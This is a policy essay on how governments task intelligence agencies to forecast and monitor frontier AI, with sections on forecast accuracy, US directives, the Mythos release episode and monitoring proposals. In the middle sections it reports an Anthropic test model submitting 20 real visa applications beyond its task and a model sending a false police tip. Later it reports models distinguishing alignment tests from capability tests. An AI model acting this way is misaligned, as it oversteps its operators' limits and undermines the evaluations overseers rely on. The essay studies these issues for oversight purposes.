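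Between August and September 2025, the same panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert put the chance at 20% by 2030 (AIgazine, *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*) and 60% by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI. This gives the 20% forecast a Brier score of 0.64 and the 60% forecast a score of 0.16. A single event can't prove that 20% was unreasonable, but the error is in the same direction as most of the others.

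Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is awkward for an intelligence agency, because superforecasters, who have the best general record, did worse than company leaders, who have a commercial reason to exaggerate.

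All these results concern forecasts over months or a few years. The 2022 study found essentially no link between short-term accuracy and people's views on risks up to 2100. An agency therefore can't assume that its best six-month forecasters hold the most reliable views about the next fifty years.

AI may also be reducing the human work that short-term forecasting requires. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, but the margin was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had won clearly. If programs can answer near-term questions this well, agencies might free some analysts for longer studies, or they might ask for more near-term answers.

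### Why the results seem to clash

These studies used different questions and scoring methods, so a reader could conclude from them that experts are hopeless, excellent or right about three-quarters of the time.

| Study | Sample | Time horizon | What counted as accurate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 2005 | 284 experts, about 82,000 estimates | Often five years or more | Probability close to the outcome | Little better than equal odds |
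| US tournament, from 2011 | 743 people, 199 events | Mostly under a year | Low Brier score | Best teams about level with Canadian analysts |
| Mandel and Barnes | 1,514 forecasts | 96% under a year | Probability close to the outcome | 76% of variation explained |
| Fye and colleagues, 2013 | Dated technology forecasts | 11 years or more | Arrival close to the forecast year | 14% successful |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements | 20 to 30 years | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | Average of 0.76 |

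Short-range questions are easier to score, and often easier to answer, because most things don't change much in six months. The long-range technology studies differ mainly in how strict they were about dates. Fye and colleagues accepted an error of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For a 1990 forecast that a weapon would appear in 2020 to count as a success, the weapon had to appear between 2011 and 2029. If it appeared in 2005, Fye and colleagues would have marked the forecast wrong, while Kott and Perconti would have given it full marks.

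Which rule is better depends on the customer. The looser one is enough for an official who wants to know whether a rival will ever have the weapon. But deciding when to replace a radar requires the date, and a forecast that is fifteen years late could be worse than none.

None of these scores measures usefulness. Fingar wrote that being completely right often matters less than giving useful information to the right people in time. A correct forecast of drone swarms was of little use to an army that ignored it. A forecast that gave a disaster a 20% chance may have been worth the money if it prompted an inexpensive precaution, even though the disaster never came. To measure usefulness, researchers would have to record what officials decided and estimate what they would have decided without the forecast, which is much harder than checking whether a predicted event happened.

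The evidence still weakens the argument that agencies neglect long-range work because it is unreliable. Accuracy varied by subject, and steady trends in information technology were among the easier ones to forecast. An agency that cared mainly about reliability should therefore have kept forecasting the easier subjects and dropped the rest, but to do that it would need to know how accurate its own forecasts had been. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations don't systematically track this. A manager at such an organisation who cuts long-range studies as unreliable may be right, but has no accuracy figures from the agency's own work to show it.

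## How governments have tasked the monitoring of frontier AI

Since 2024, two US presidents have published orders that give the intelligence agencies tasks on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the rankings in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework are secret, these orders offer an unusual view of what the president wants from the agencies. The government has clearly noticed frontier AI, but it is less clear whether anyone has asked the agencies how it may develop over several years, or only what it can do now and how the government can use it.

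### What two presidents asked for

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden signed as NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, required ODNI and the National Security Council's staff to review the priorities framework within 90 days. They were to recommend changes that would help the agencies identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI and to related industries such as chipmaking. The memorandum made rivals' operations against American AI companies a top intelligence priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024). An agency could satisfy that priority by tracking spies and hackers, without judging what AI might do in five years.

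The review was due on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump took office. ODNI also had 180 days, until April, to list the ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain. Many of the officials who set these deadlines had left before the work was due.

Parts of Biden's memorandum looked ahead. It described the forces behind recent AI progress, such as better algorithms and growing investment, as showing "little sign of abating". It directed the Commerce Department to build an "enduring capability" to test frontier models before release, with their developers' agreement, for risks including hacking, biological weapons and autonomous behaviour. The department's AI Safety Institute also had to report its findings to the president at least once a year. Of the American tasks described here, this annual report came closest to lasting monitoring, but it covered only existing models and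 was produced by a standards body rather than an intelligence agency.

The Trump administration paid more attention to rivals' technology. The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, called for intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, lists the Energy Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, among the bodies that would help. The plan also asked the Pentagon and ODNI for regular "AI net assessments" comparing how far American and rival security services had adopted AI. Hegseth had abolished the Office of Net Assessment four months before the plan was published.

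The Annual Threat Assessment is a report, not an order, but it shows what the agencies tell Congress and the public about AI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major subtheme of the March 2026 edition and notes that the agencies discussed combat and economic competition but not disinformation. Liberty Nation News' *2026 annual threat assessment released* (2026) quotes the introduction, where the agencies write that in some cases "a near-term focus may help head off greater threats in the future". That is a fair defence of a one-year horizon, and AI can change a great deal in a year, but an official planning for 2030 also needs assessments that look further ahead.

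Trump signed another national security memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It rescinded NSM-25, and with it the order for an annual report to the president on frontier models. Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. This order covers everything from chips to finished applications, as well as foreign AI policies. It is much broader than the 2024 order about spies, and it is the clearest public instruction to study foreign AI, but it specifies no deadline, product or time horizon.

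Eleven other tasks in the same memorandum have deadlines of 90 or 120 days. Seven concern the rules, equipment and staff the government needs for its own use of AI, such as faster purchasing and a training course. Three concern security and testing, and the last is a classified annex. The Director shared responsibility for six of the eleven, all due on 3 October.

The order to study foreign AI has no deadline, which may protect the subject better than a fixed date would, since a standing priority should not expire after 120 days. But it may also harm the work. Simon argued that managers spend their time on whatever is due, and the Director's staff had six tasks with deadlines to finish before anyone would ask about this one.

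| Document | Adopting AI | Cyber defence | Counter-espionage | Foreign capabilities now | Dated assessment of future capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, October 2024 | A main objective | Voluntary model tests that cover hacking | Review of intelligence priorities; list of threats to the supply chain | Adversaries' use of AI, in a classified annex | None public; yearly report on models already tested |
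| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | A main objective | Sharing of information about threats | Help for companies against theft | Intelligence on foreign frontier projects; comparisons of adoption | None |
| Annual Threat Assessment, March 2026 | Not an order | Not an order | Not an order | Describes AI in combat and economic competition | Looks mainly one year ahead |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | None reported | Voluntary government review before release | None reported | None reported | None reported |
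| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Main theme, with most of the deadlines | Security practices and test methods in 120 days | Partnerships with companies in 120 days | Priority for collection and analysis, with no deadline | None public |

Officials mostly asked for work that would help them with decisions they already faced. A defense secretary has to decide this year which AI systems to buy and how to protect them. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House's official summary of NSPM-11, presents the directive mainly as a way to get the best AI to soldiers and intelligence staff. These requests fit two explanations equally well, that tasking discourages long-range work and that customers don't want it, because the person who sets the tasking here is also the customer.

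*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* gives two former officials' assessments of the new memorandum. Michael Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change between the Biden and Trump policies for security agencies. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes one clear difference. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models, while Trump's approach brings testing into the security agencies and makes it a condition of their contracts. Testing a purchased system for reliability will reveal a lot about that system, but not necessarily where the field is heading.

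### The Mythos episode

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

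By early June, Anthropic was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Mythos had become a major driver of government discussions about AI and hacking, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). A new OpenAI cybersecurity model had added to the concern, and the federal cyber agency was preparing a binding directive on AI-enabled threats.

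Trump's executive order of 2 June encouraged developers to let the government review powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The review was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. This account comes from *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, which regards the result as a licensing system in practice.

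The government went from a voluntary review to a forced withdrawal in ten days. It had the power to act quickly, but it seems to have worked out its rules as the models were arriving. A long-range assessment might have helped. On the earlier trend, a model as good at exploiting flaws as Mythos would have appeared around November 2026, so a forecast made in 2025 could have warned officials to have rules ready within about a year. The agencies may have written such a forecast in secret. The outside forecasters surveyed in the winter of 2024–25 underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test.

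The review process outlived the alarm over Mythos and will probably last. By October, Lawfare was describing a general system for new models. But each pre-release review assesses whether one model is safe to release that month, which is close to current intelligence. The reviews would also show a trend if the same team gave each model the same tests and kept the results. Outsiders cannot tell whether the team does this, and in November *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

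The demand also followed a shock, as it did after Sputnik. Hacking is unusually easy for officials to act on because software companies can fix a flaw within days. If a model gradually made it easier to design a pathogen or to automate AI research, the government might have no equally obvious moment to respond.

### Spies at the laboratories

Congress has also asked about AI, but its best-known question to the intelligence agencies in 2026 again concerned a present danger. In July the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on foreign spying at American AI laboratories. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials told the committee US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

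Three months earlier, the White House had accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Government Executive. In distillation, a developer sends huge numbers of questions to someone else's model and uses the answers to build an imitation. A company can lose much of the value of its research this way even if nobody breaks into its computers.

If the witnesses were right, counter-espionage was still falling short almost two years after Biden made it a top priority. That supports the RAND team's view that formal priorities only loosely control what agencies do, though other explanations are possible, such as attempts at theft growing faster than the defences. But a bias against long-range work cannot explain this shortfall, because the spying was already happening and had identifiable victims.

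### A task force with 120 days

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, his new Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", named after the president's preferred term for AI. The other three leaders also already had government jobs, as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and head of the government's personnel office. All four report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

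The White House AI task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and part of its purpose is to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this period began when the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027.

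At that meeting, the leaders agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other research with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability", which includes whether developers can keep their models within limits. This scope is the best evidence that the government's interest had grown beyond the hacking threat from Mythos.

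The commissioned report also resembles the trial that Simon's theory suggests, in which a long study gets a deadline and a named reader. But the science advisers are not intelligence analysts, and a single report describes a changing technology at only one point in time. A conclusion in February that models cannot yet do something dangerous could be out of date by summer.

Most of the task force's other work concerns companies' present behaviour. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a reporting system that Pentagon official Emil Michael is building to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and attempts to get round models' safeguards. Clayton and the National Cyber Director lead a working group on a voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September. According to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), the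 leaders discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, and the task force was concentrating on how to use existing law.

On 20 October Clayton said that recommendations would come in stages but declined to promise a date, Yang Chen (2026) reported on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. No recommendations were publicly known by early December, when the task force had more than two months left.

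The day after the first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber agency issued more concrete, voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance centers on the "control incident", in which the AI itself takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. In an ordinary cyber incident, by contrast, someone attacks a computer system. An event can count as a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the company.

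Anthropic told a test model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Officials processed none of them. Anthropic reported the submissions to the government and disclosed them publicly in October.

This system could support long-range work as well as current intelligence, even though each incident report describes the recent past. The guidance asks companies to share near-misses as well as incidents, and Hoefer argues that a large collection could show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. Analysts could then see whether control problems become more common as models improve. But someone would need time to study the whole collection, instead of passing each alarming report to a busy official. The guidance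 is also voluntary, and a company may hesitate to write a candid report that could help a regulator or an opponent in court.

Clayton approves the ranks in the priorities framework, so the person responsible for AI policy can also direct more collectors and analysts to AI, which was harder under every earlier arrangement. But he now leads a body that is supposed to keep America ahead and prevent overregulation, while his analysts may have to tell the president that AI is more dangerous than the policy assumes. The dismissals and the closure of the Strategic Futures Group in 2025 give them reason to be careful about saying so.

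These efforts, including a president's decision to put his intelligence chief in charge of AI, show that governments are paying attention to it. But the publicly known orders call for separate products with short deadlines, and none requires an agency to keep a forecast of AI capabilities up to date.

### Britain's testing institute

In November 2023 Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the science department and mainly studies the most capable models. Its staff do not have to write daily briefings about wars, so a crisis abroad is less likely to take up their time.

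The institute tests models under agreements with their developers, often before release. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests on more than 30 models. Models completed about half of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. The length of the hacking tasks they could complete without help was doubling roughly every eight months.

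Officials can learn from repeated tests how quickly AI capabilities are changing, which they cannot learn from a review of a single model. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold in two years, and an official can ask what should be ready by then. The institute's measurements make a forecast much easier to write and check, though they are not a forecast themselves, because the trend could change. The institute also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, in which independent experts review research on AI's capabilities and risks.

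The United States has similar testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025, the centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American ones. The British institute's advantage is therefore more its record of publishing results over time than its ability to test models.

Developers give Britain's AI monitoring body access voluntarily, and it cannot test a secret model in a foreign laboratory. Companies now release important models so often that urgent tests could crowd out slower research, much as Simon feared for planning units. Britain's example shows that a government can pay for continuous monitoring of AI, but there is little public evidence that the results have changed ministers' decisions.

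### How AI differs from the older cases

The four older technologies were all foreign government projects, but private American companies hold much of the most important evidence about frontier AI. Biden's 2024 memorandum acknowledged that the computing power and expertise were concentrated in the private sector. Nguyen writes that the security agencies are among the largest customers of a technology they "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

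Even the companies do not always know what their models have done. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. An intelligence agency that relied entirely on the company would have learned of the event more than two months late, and collecting more intelligence abroad would not have helped.

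American law also makes domestic companies harder for intelligence agencies to study than foreign ones. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA any internal security role. Executive Order 12333, which has governed intelligence work since 1981, restricts what agencies may collect about "United States persons", which include most companies incorporated in the country. Agencies may use public information and information that a company agrees to provide, under rules that the attorney general approves. These limits, which protect Americans from surveillance, help explain why so many recent arrangements with AI companies are voluntary.

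Unreleased models also complicate the study of foreign AI. An analyst who compared a Chinese laboratory's secret models with the ones Americans can buy would underestimate how far the laboratory is behind its rivals, because American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. An accurate comparison needs evidence from both sides. The Office of Net Assessment existed to make such comparisons.

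Far more information is public about frontier AI than was public in the Soviet cases. AI companies publish test results, sell access to their models and sometimes reveal how their research is going. Groups such as Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute already publish dated forecasts or score old ones.

This strengthens the case that the government may not need long-range AI studies from its intelligence agencies, since it can read outsiders' forecasts for free and save its analysts for secrets. The argument works well for general progress in AI but less well for a foreign military project or a rival government's reaction to a breakthrough, because outsiders lack the secret evidence. Somebody in government also has to notice the public forecasts and bring them to an official who can act.

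The greatest difference may be speed. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

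At seven times the old pace, this measure improves as much in two months as it used to in fourteen. If that pace continued after the task force's February deadline, the next six months would bring as much improvement as three and a half years used to. The data come from one company, and a given fall in loss does not predictably produce new abilities. But an analyst who had extended the steady 2022 to 2025 trend would have been wrong within months.

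The speed of change in AI weakens one of the incentives against long-range work. In the earlier hypothetical, the analyst would probably move to another post before anyone could tell whether a technology study was right. With AI, an analyst can see how a two-year forecast turned out while still in the same post. Analysts could also learn from their mistakes, as the volunteers did in the American forecasting tournament. If agencies still produced few AI forecasts under these conditions, slow feedback would not be a good explanation.

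The speed of AI progress also makes long-horizon assessment harder. A 400-hour study takes ten weeks of full-time work, and reviewers at other agencies may need several more. A new model could overturn the study's conclusions before an official reads it. Short updates to a standing forecast might suit AI better than a long study every four years. They would also make current intelligence and long-horizon assessment harder to separate, since an analyst who revises a two-year forecast every month is doing both.

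### What remains secret

Public orders are an incomplete record of tasking. Biden's memorandum had a classified annex that covered, among other things, adversaries' use of AI, and Trump ordered a classified annex for NSPM-11 within 90 days. Either annex could require a year-by-year forecast of Chinese AI to 2035. The president can also ask for such a forecast in a morning briefing, and the National Intelligence Council can start one without a public order.

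Some evidence suggests that governments are not hiding a large programme of this kind. Officials who want companies and allies to prepare for future AI have some reason to publish at least part of a forecast, as the agencies did with Global Trends. NSPM-11 also directs the State Department to plan how to share ODNI's findings on foreign AI with allies. But this evidence is weak, because a government may want to hide how much it knows about a rival's laboratories.

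The public record therefore shows a specific gap in tasking rather than general neglect. Presidents have often asked publicly for AI that agencies can use, for protection against hackers and thieves, and for intelligence on foreign technology. They have not publicly asked the agencies for a regularly updated judgment of what AI will be able to do and when. An official with clearance could find out within a day whether anyone has asked for one in secret.

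## Proposals for watching AI, tested against the evidence

Four recent American proposals would change how the government learns about frontier AI. They are mostly meant to move information between companies and agencies that seldom share it now, so they address poor access more directly than tasking. Poor access was probably the main reason American analysts missed the full extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme. But analysts with excellent access can still spend all their time on current reporting.

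### The four proposals

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and agencies would exchange sensitive information every day. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wrote it in July, just after the government's dispute with Anthropic over Mythos. Companies would send the centre suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, findings about what their models can do, and signs of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. Agencies would add classified intelligence. A small core of staff with security clearances, some on loan from companies and other agencies, would combine the material, test models and report back to both sides.

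The centre would start with biology. Companies and agencies already exchange some information about hacking, which is common, but they have no established channel for sharing information about biological misuse. Hersman cites a 2025 test on which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though she acknowledges that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the White House make an existing agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the "federal fusion point for AI risk information". ODNI's staff would supply secret intelligence, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would supply what companies and outside testers report. The information would go to agencies that defend computer networks, the chief AI officers of federal departments,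 and industry. An ODNI manager would also set up a team to track rivals' computing power, models, researchers and strategy.

The memo's most useful idea for long-range work is a set of indicators that show when AI is close to a dangerous level of ability. Rosen and Covino want officials to decide in advance how they will respond when an indicator reaches that level, for example by tightening export controls.

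*Beyond Corporate Promises*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes sharing intelligence mainly with AI developers. Security agencies would give them intelligence about hackers and advice on protecting their models, and companies would report the attacks they see. Staff at existing bodies, rather than a new office, would handle the exchange. These bodies include a federal cyber defence group and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Agencies could not share some intelligence without revealing its source, but they could still pass on what they have learned from running secure buildings and networks. CSET also wants companies to publish much more about their models and how they manage risks.

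The broadest plan comes from the think tank CNAS. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) would make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks, with 100 staff and $59.2 million a year. CAISI would receive models and test results from companies, and a White House working group would combine its findings with those of other agencies. The group would report to Congress every quarter on the state of AI, the remaining risks and any new powers it needs. The budget funds posts for specialists in hacking, biology and Chinese influence, among others, but none specifically for forecasting.

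### Five questions

The earlier evidence suggests asking whether each proposal would change what analysts are promoted for, protect their time in a crisis, give them a committed reader, score their forecasts, and survive a change of government.

| | Hersman | Rosen and Covino | CSET | Egan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | No change | No change | No change | No change, but higher pay |
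| Time in a crisis | Unprotected; the centre also handles crisis warnings | Partly protected; outside experts help in emergencies | Unprotected | Partly protected; reports have fixed dates, but come more often if risks grow |
| Committed reader | Companies and agencies, with no duty to act | Officials who have agreed on responses in advance | Developers, with no duty to act | Congress, with no duty to act |
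| Scored forecasts | No | No, though the indicators would make it easier | No | No |
| Change of government | Depends on whether Congress gives it a legal basis | CAISI would have a law behind it; ODNI's new role might not | Existing channels might last | Reports required by law would probably last; the working group might not |

None of the plans addresses promotion. An analyst on loan to Hersman's centre would presumably still depend on their home agency for promotion, and if managers there judge analysts by how many daily items they produce, spending a year on a long study could hurt the analyst's career. Hersman models the centre's legal powers on those of the National Counterterrorism Center, where Nolan found analysts overloaded with information. She doesn't propose copying those working conditions, but a centre that shares threat reports all day could easily end up with them.

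Rosen and Covino propose a reserve of outside experts with security clearances whom the government could call up in an emergency. This would give long-term studies some protection during a crisis, perhaps unintentionally, because permanent analysts could continue them while the reserve handled the urgent work. But managers might assign both groups to the emergency, so the rules would have to protect the permanent analysts' time explicitly.

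The agreed responses in the same memo address readership better than anything in the other three plans. Egan and colleagues also suggest triggers, but theirs would only require a more detailed report. Congress could receive that report and do nothing, much as Kissinger's office did not use a study of India's nuclear programme before the 1974 test.

A later president can easily remove a role that rests only on a White House order, as Trump did when he rescinded Biden's AI memorandum by signing another one. Egan and colleagues give another example, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which an executive order created in 2021 and which completed only three major investigations. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members before they had finished an inquiry into Chinese hacking of telephone companies. A role created by law has more protection, although the Office of Technology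 Assessment was created by law and still lost its budget.

These plans were meant to solve other problems, so it would be unfair to call them failures on this basis. But any of them could create an office that produces daily alerts about AI and few judgments about where it is going.

### What outsiders can measure

Two private research groups, METR and Epoch AI, already do part of this monitoring. METR gives AI models tasks that people have also done and ranks each task by how long people took to do it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's original plot, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled every four months. Epoch AI combines many tests into a capability index and checks whether progress is speeding up. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration in one of four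 measures, possibly because that measure allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools.

These groups do well on several of the five questions. Their researchers don't have to brief a president each morning, elections don't replace their managers, and anyone can check their published results later. But no official has to read those results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the measurements are becoming harder to make. METR recently added tasks that require judgment, including one in which models designed new tests for METR's own use. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Progress on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be a poor guide to progress on other work.

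Outsiders also see new models late. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. One remedy would be to tell governments about a model before its training starts. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) argues that this would give testers time to prepare and make a panicked government response less likely.

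OpenAI's pretraining data show how long the delay can be. The acceleration that Cotra and Denain calculated for METR began around February 2026, but outsiders couldn't see it until OpenAI published the figures in November, about nine months later. Outsiders still disagree about the cause. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years and then benefited from all its delayed improvements at once. If so, the acceleration could be temporary. OpenAI's own researchers are much better placed to know whether this explanation is right.

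Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In return, a company could leave the project unannounced and remove its own private information from the report. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it objected to such removals. A foresight office that works close to officials faces a similar trade-off between access and independence.

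METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered Anthropic alone, in more depth. METR estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped competitors, so readers can see only part of the reasoning behind the estimate.

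METR and the companies can see little of what foreign governments are doing in secret, so intelligence agencies would still have to supply that evidence. Somebody also has to combine it with the evidence from METR and the companies.

### A standing assessment

One way to combine them is a standing assessment, a forecast that an analyst updates on fixed dates. The example below is invented except for the starting lag, which is close to the seven or eight months that Rosen and Covino give for China.

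The question is whether the best public Chinese model will be less than three months behind the best public American one on 31 December 2028. The analyst follows three indicators, one from public tests, one from trade and satellite data, and one from secret sources. Every quarter the analyst gives a probability and a short explanation.

| Review | Chinese lag on public tests | Chinese AI computing power as a share of American | Secret evidence of stronger Chinese models | Probability |
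|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 7.5 months | 15% | None | 10% |
| April 2027 | 7 months | 15% | None | 10% |
| July 2027 | 6 months | 18% | One doubtful report | 15% |
| October 2027 | 5 months | 22% | Two independent reports | 30% |

Officials have set a threshold of 25% because preparing early would cost $200 million, while being unprepared for a small gap would cost $800 million. If preparing prevents the whole loss, it is worth the cost once the probability passes 200/800, or 25%. The forecast crosses the threshold in October, about 15 months before the deadline. A named official at the Commerce Department then has 30 days to act or to explain to Congress in writing why no action is needed.

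The analyst needs a reward long before 2028. In the earlier example of an analyst's career, daily items earned an average of 0.1 credits per hour. Suppose each quarterly update takes 50 hours and earns 5 credits if a reviewer finds the reasoning sound. Eight updates take 400 hours and earn 40 credits, the same hourly rate as daily items. An analyst who changes jobs after a year keeps the 20 credits from four updates, and the next analyst takes over the forecast with a full record of why it changed.

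Reviewers could still reward updates that are well written but wrong. The analyst should therefore also predict next quarter's lag, which can be checked within three months. The agency should calculate a Brier score for the main forecasts once their outcomes are known. It would need dozens of questions to judge whether an analyst forecasts well.

In a crisis, a manager will be tempted to take the 50 hours for something urgent. A rule could allow only the Commerce official to postpone an update. That official would be expecting a report and would notice if it didn't arrive, whereas nobody noticed when the hypothetical chip researchers lost their hours.

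The same official might press the analyst to keep the forecast at 24% to avoid having to act. A second forecast, by outsiders who see only the public evidence, would make that pressure harder to hide. If they said 40% and the analyst said 24%, the analyst would have to explain the difference.

Someone must also decide in advance exactly what counts as crossing a line. Anthropic has a threshold for AI "dramatically" speeding up its own progress. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. In an early November document for investors, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's study that Anthropic apparently already had. If a numerical definition leaves that much room for argument, a vague one would be useless.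 In the Chinese example, officials would need to choose the tests and name a judge at the start.

### Objections and replies

A forecast of 30% can look more exact than the evidence behind it. Capability indices have the same problem, because a ten-point gain at the bottom of a scale may not equal one at the top. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Epoch AI's index to IQ in this respect. Measuring the lag between countries in months avoids part of the problem, because an analyst only has to know when each country's models first reached a given score, not how much better that score is than the one below it. The post also warns that several indices may rise together because they share a flaw, which is harder to address. For the probability itself, the analyst can give a range and reasons alongside the number, since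 a vague "may" would sound more modest but couldn't be scored for accuracy.

Companies can also learn to do well on an indicator without making the progress it was meant to track, or make progress it doesn't measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to use pretraining loss in shared safety standards. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore push companies to get more from that stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, illustrates how much that stage can matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

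Even an honest company can produce misleading results. METR's *Notes* reports that recent models are getting better at telling tests of alignment from tests of ability, often because the setting looks fake. It also reports that about half of the programming solutions that passed one well-known test were not good enough for the software's maintainers.

Using three different kinds of indicator helps, because a Chinese company could train a model to do well on public tests but would find it harder to fake its computing power and the secret reports as well. However, the indicators will sometimes disagree. OpenAI's loss data show a sharp break in the trend, while two broader capability indices do not. METR researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och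 kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), but this is only a hypothesis. An analyst has to judge such conflicts without a formula.

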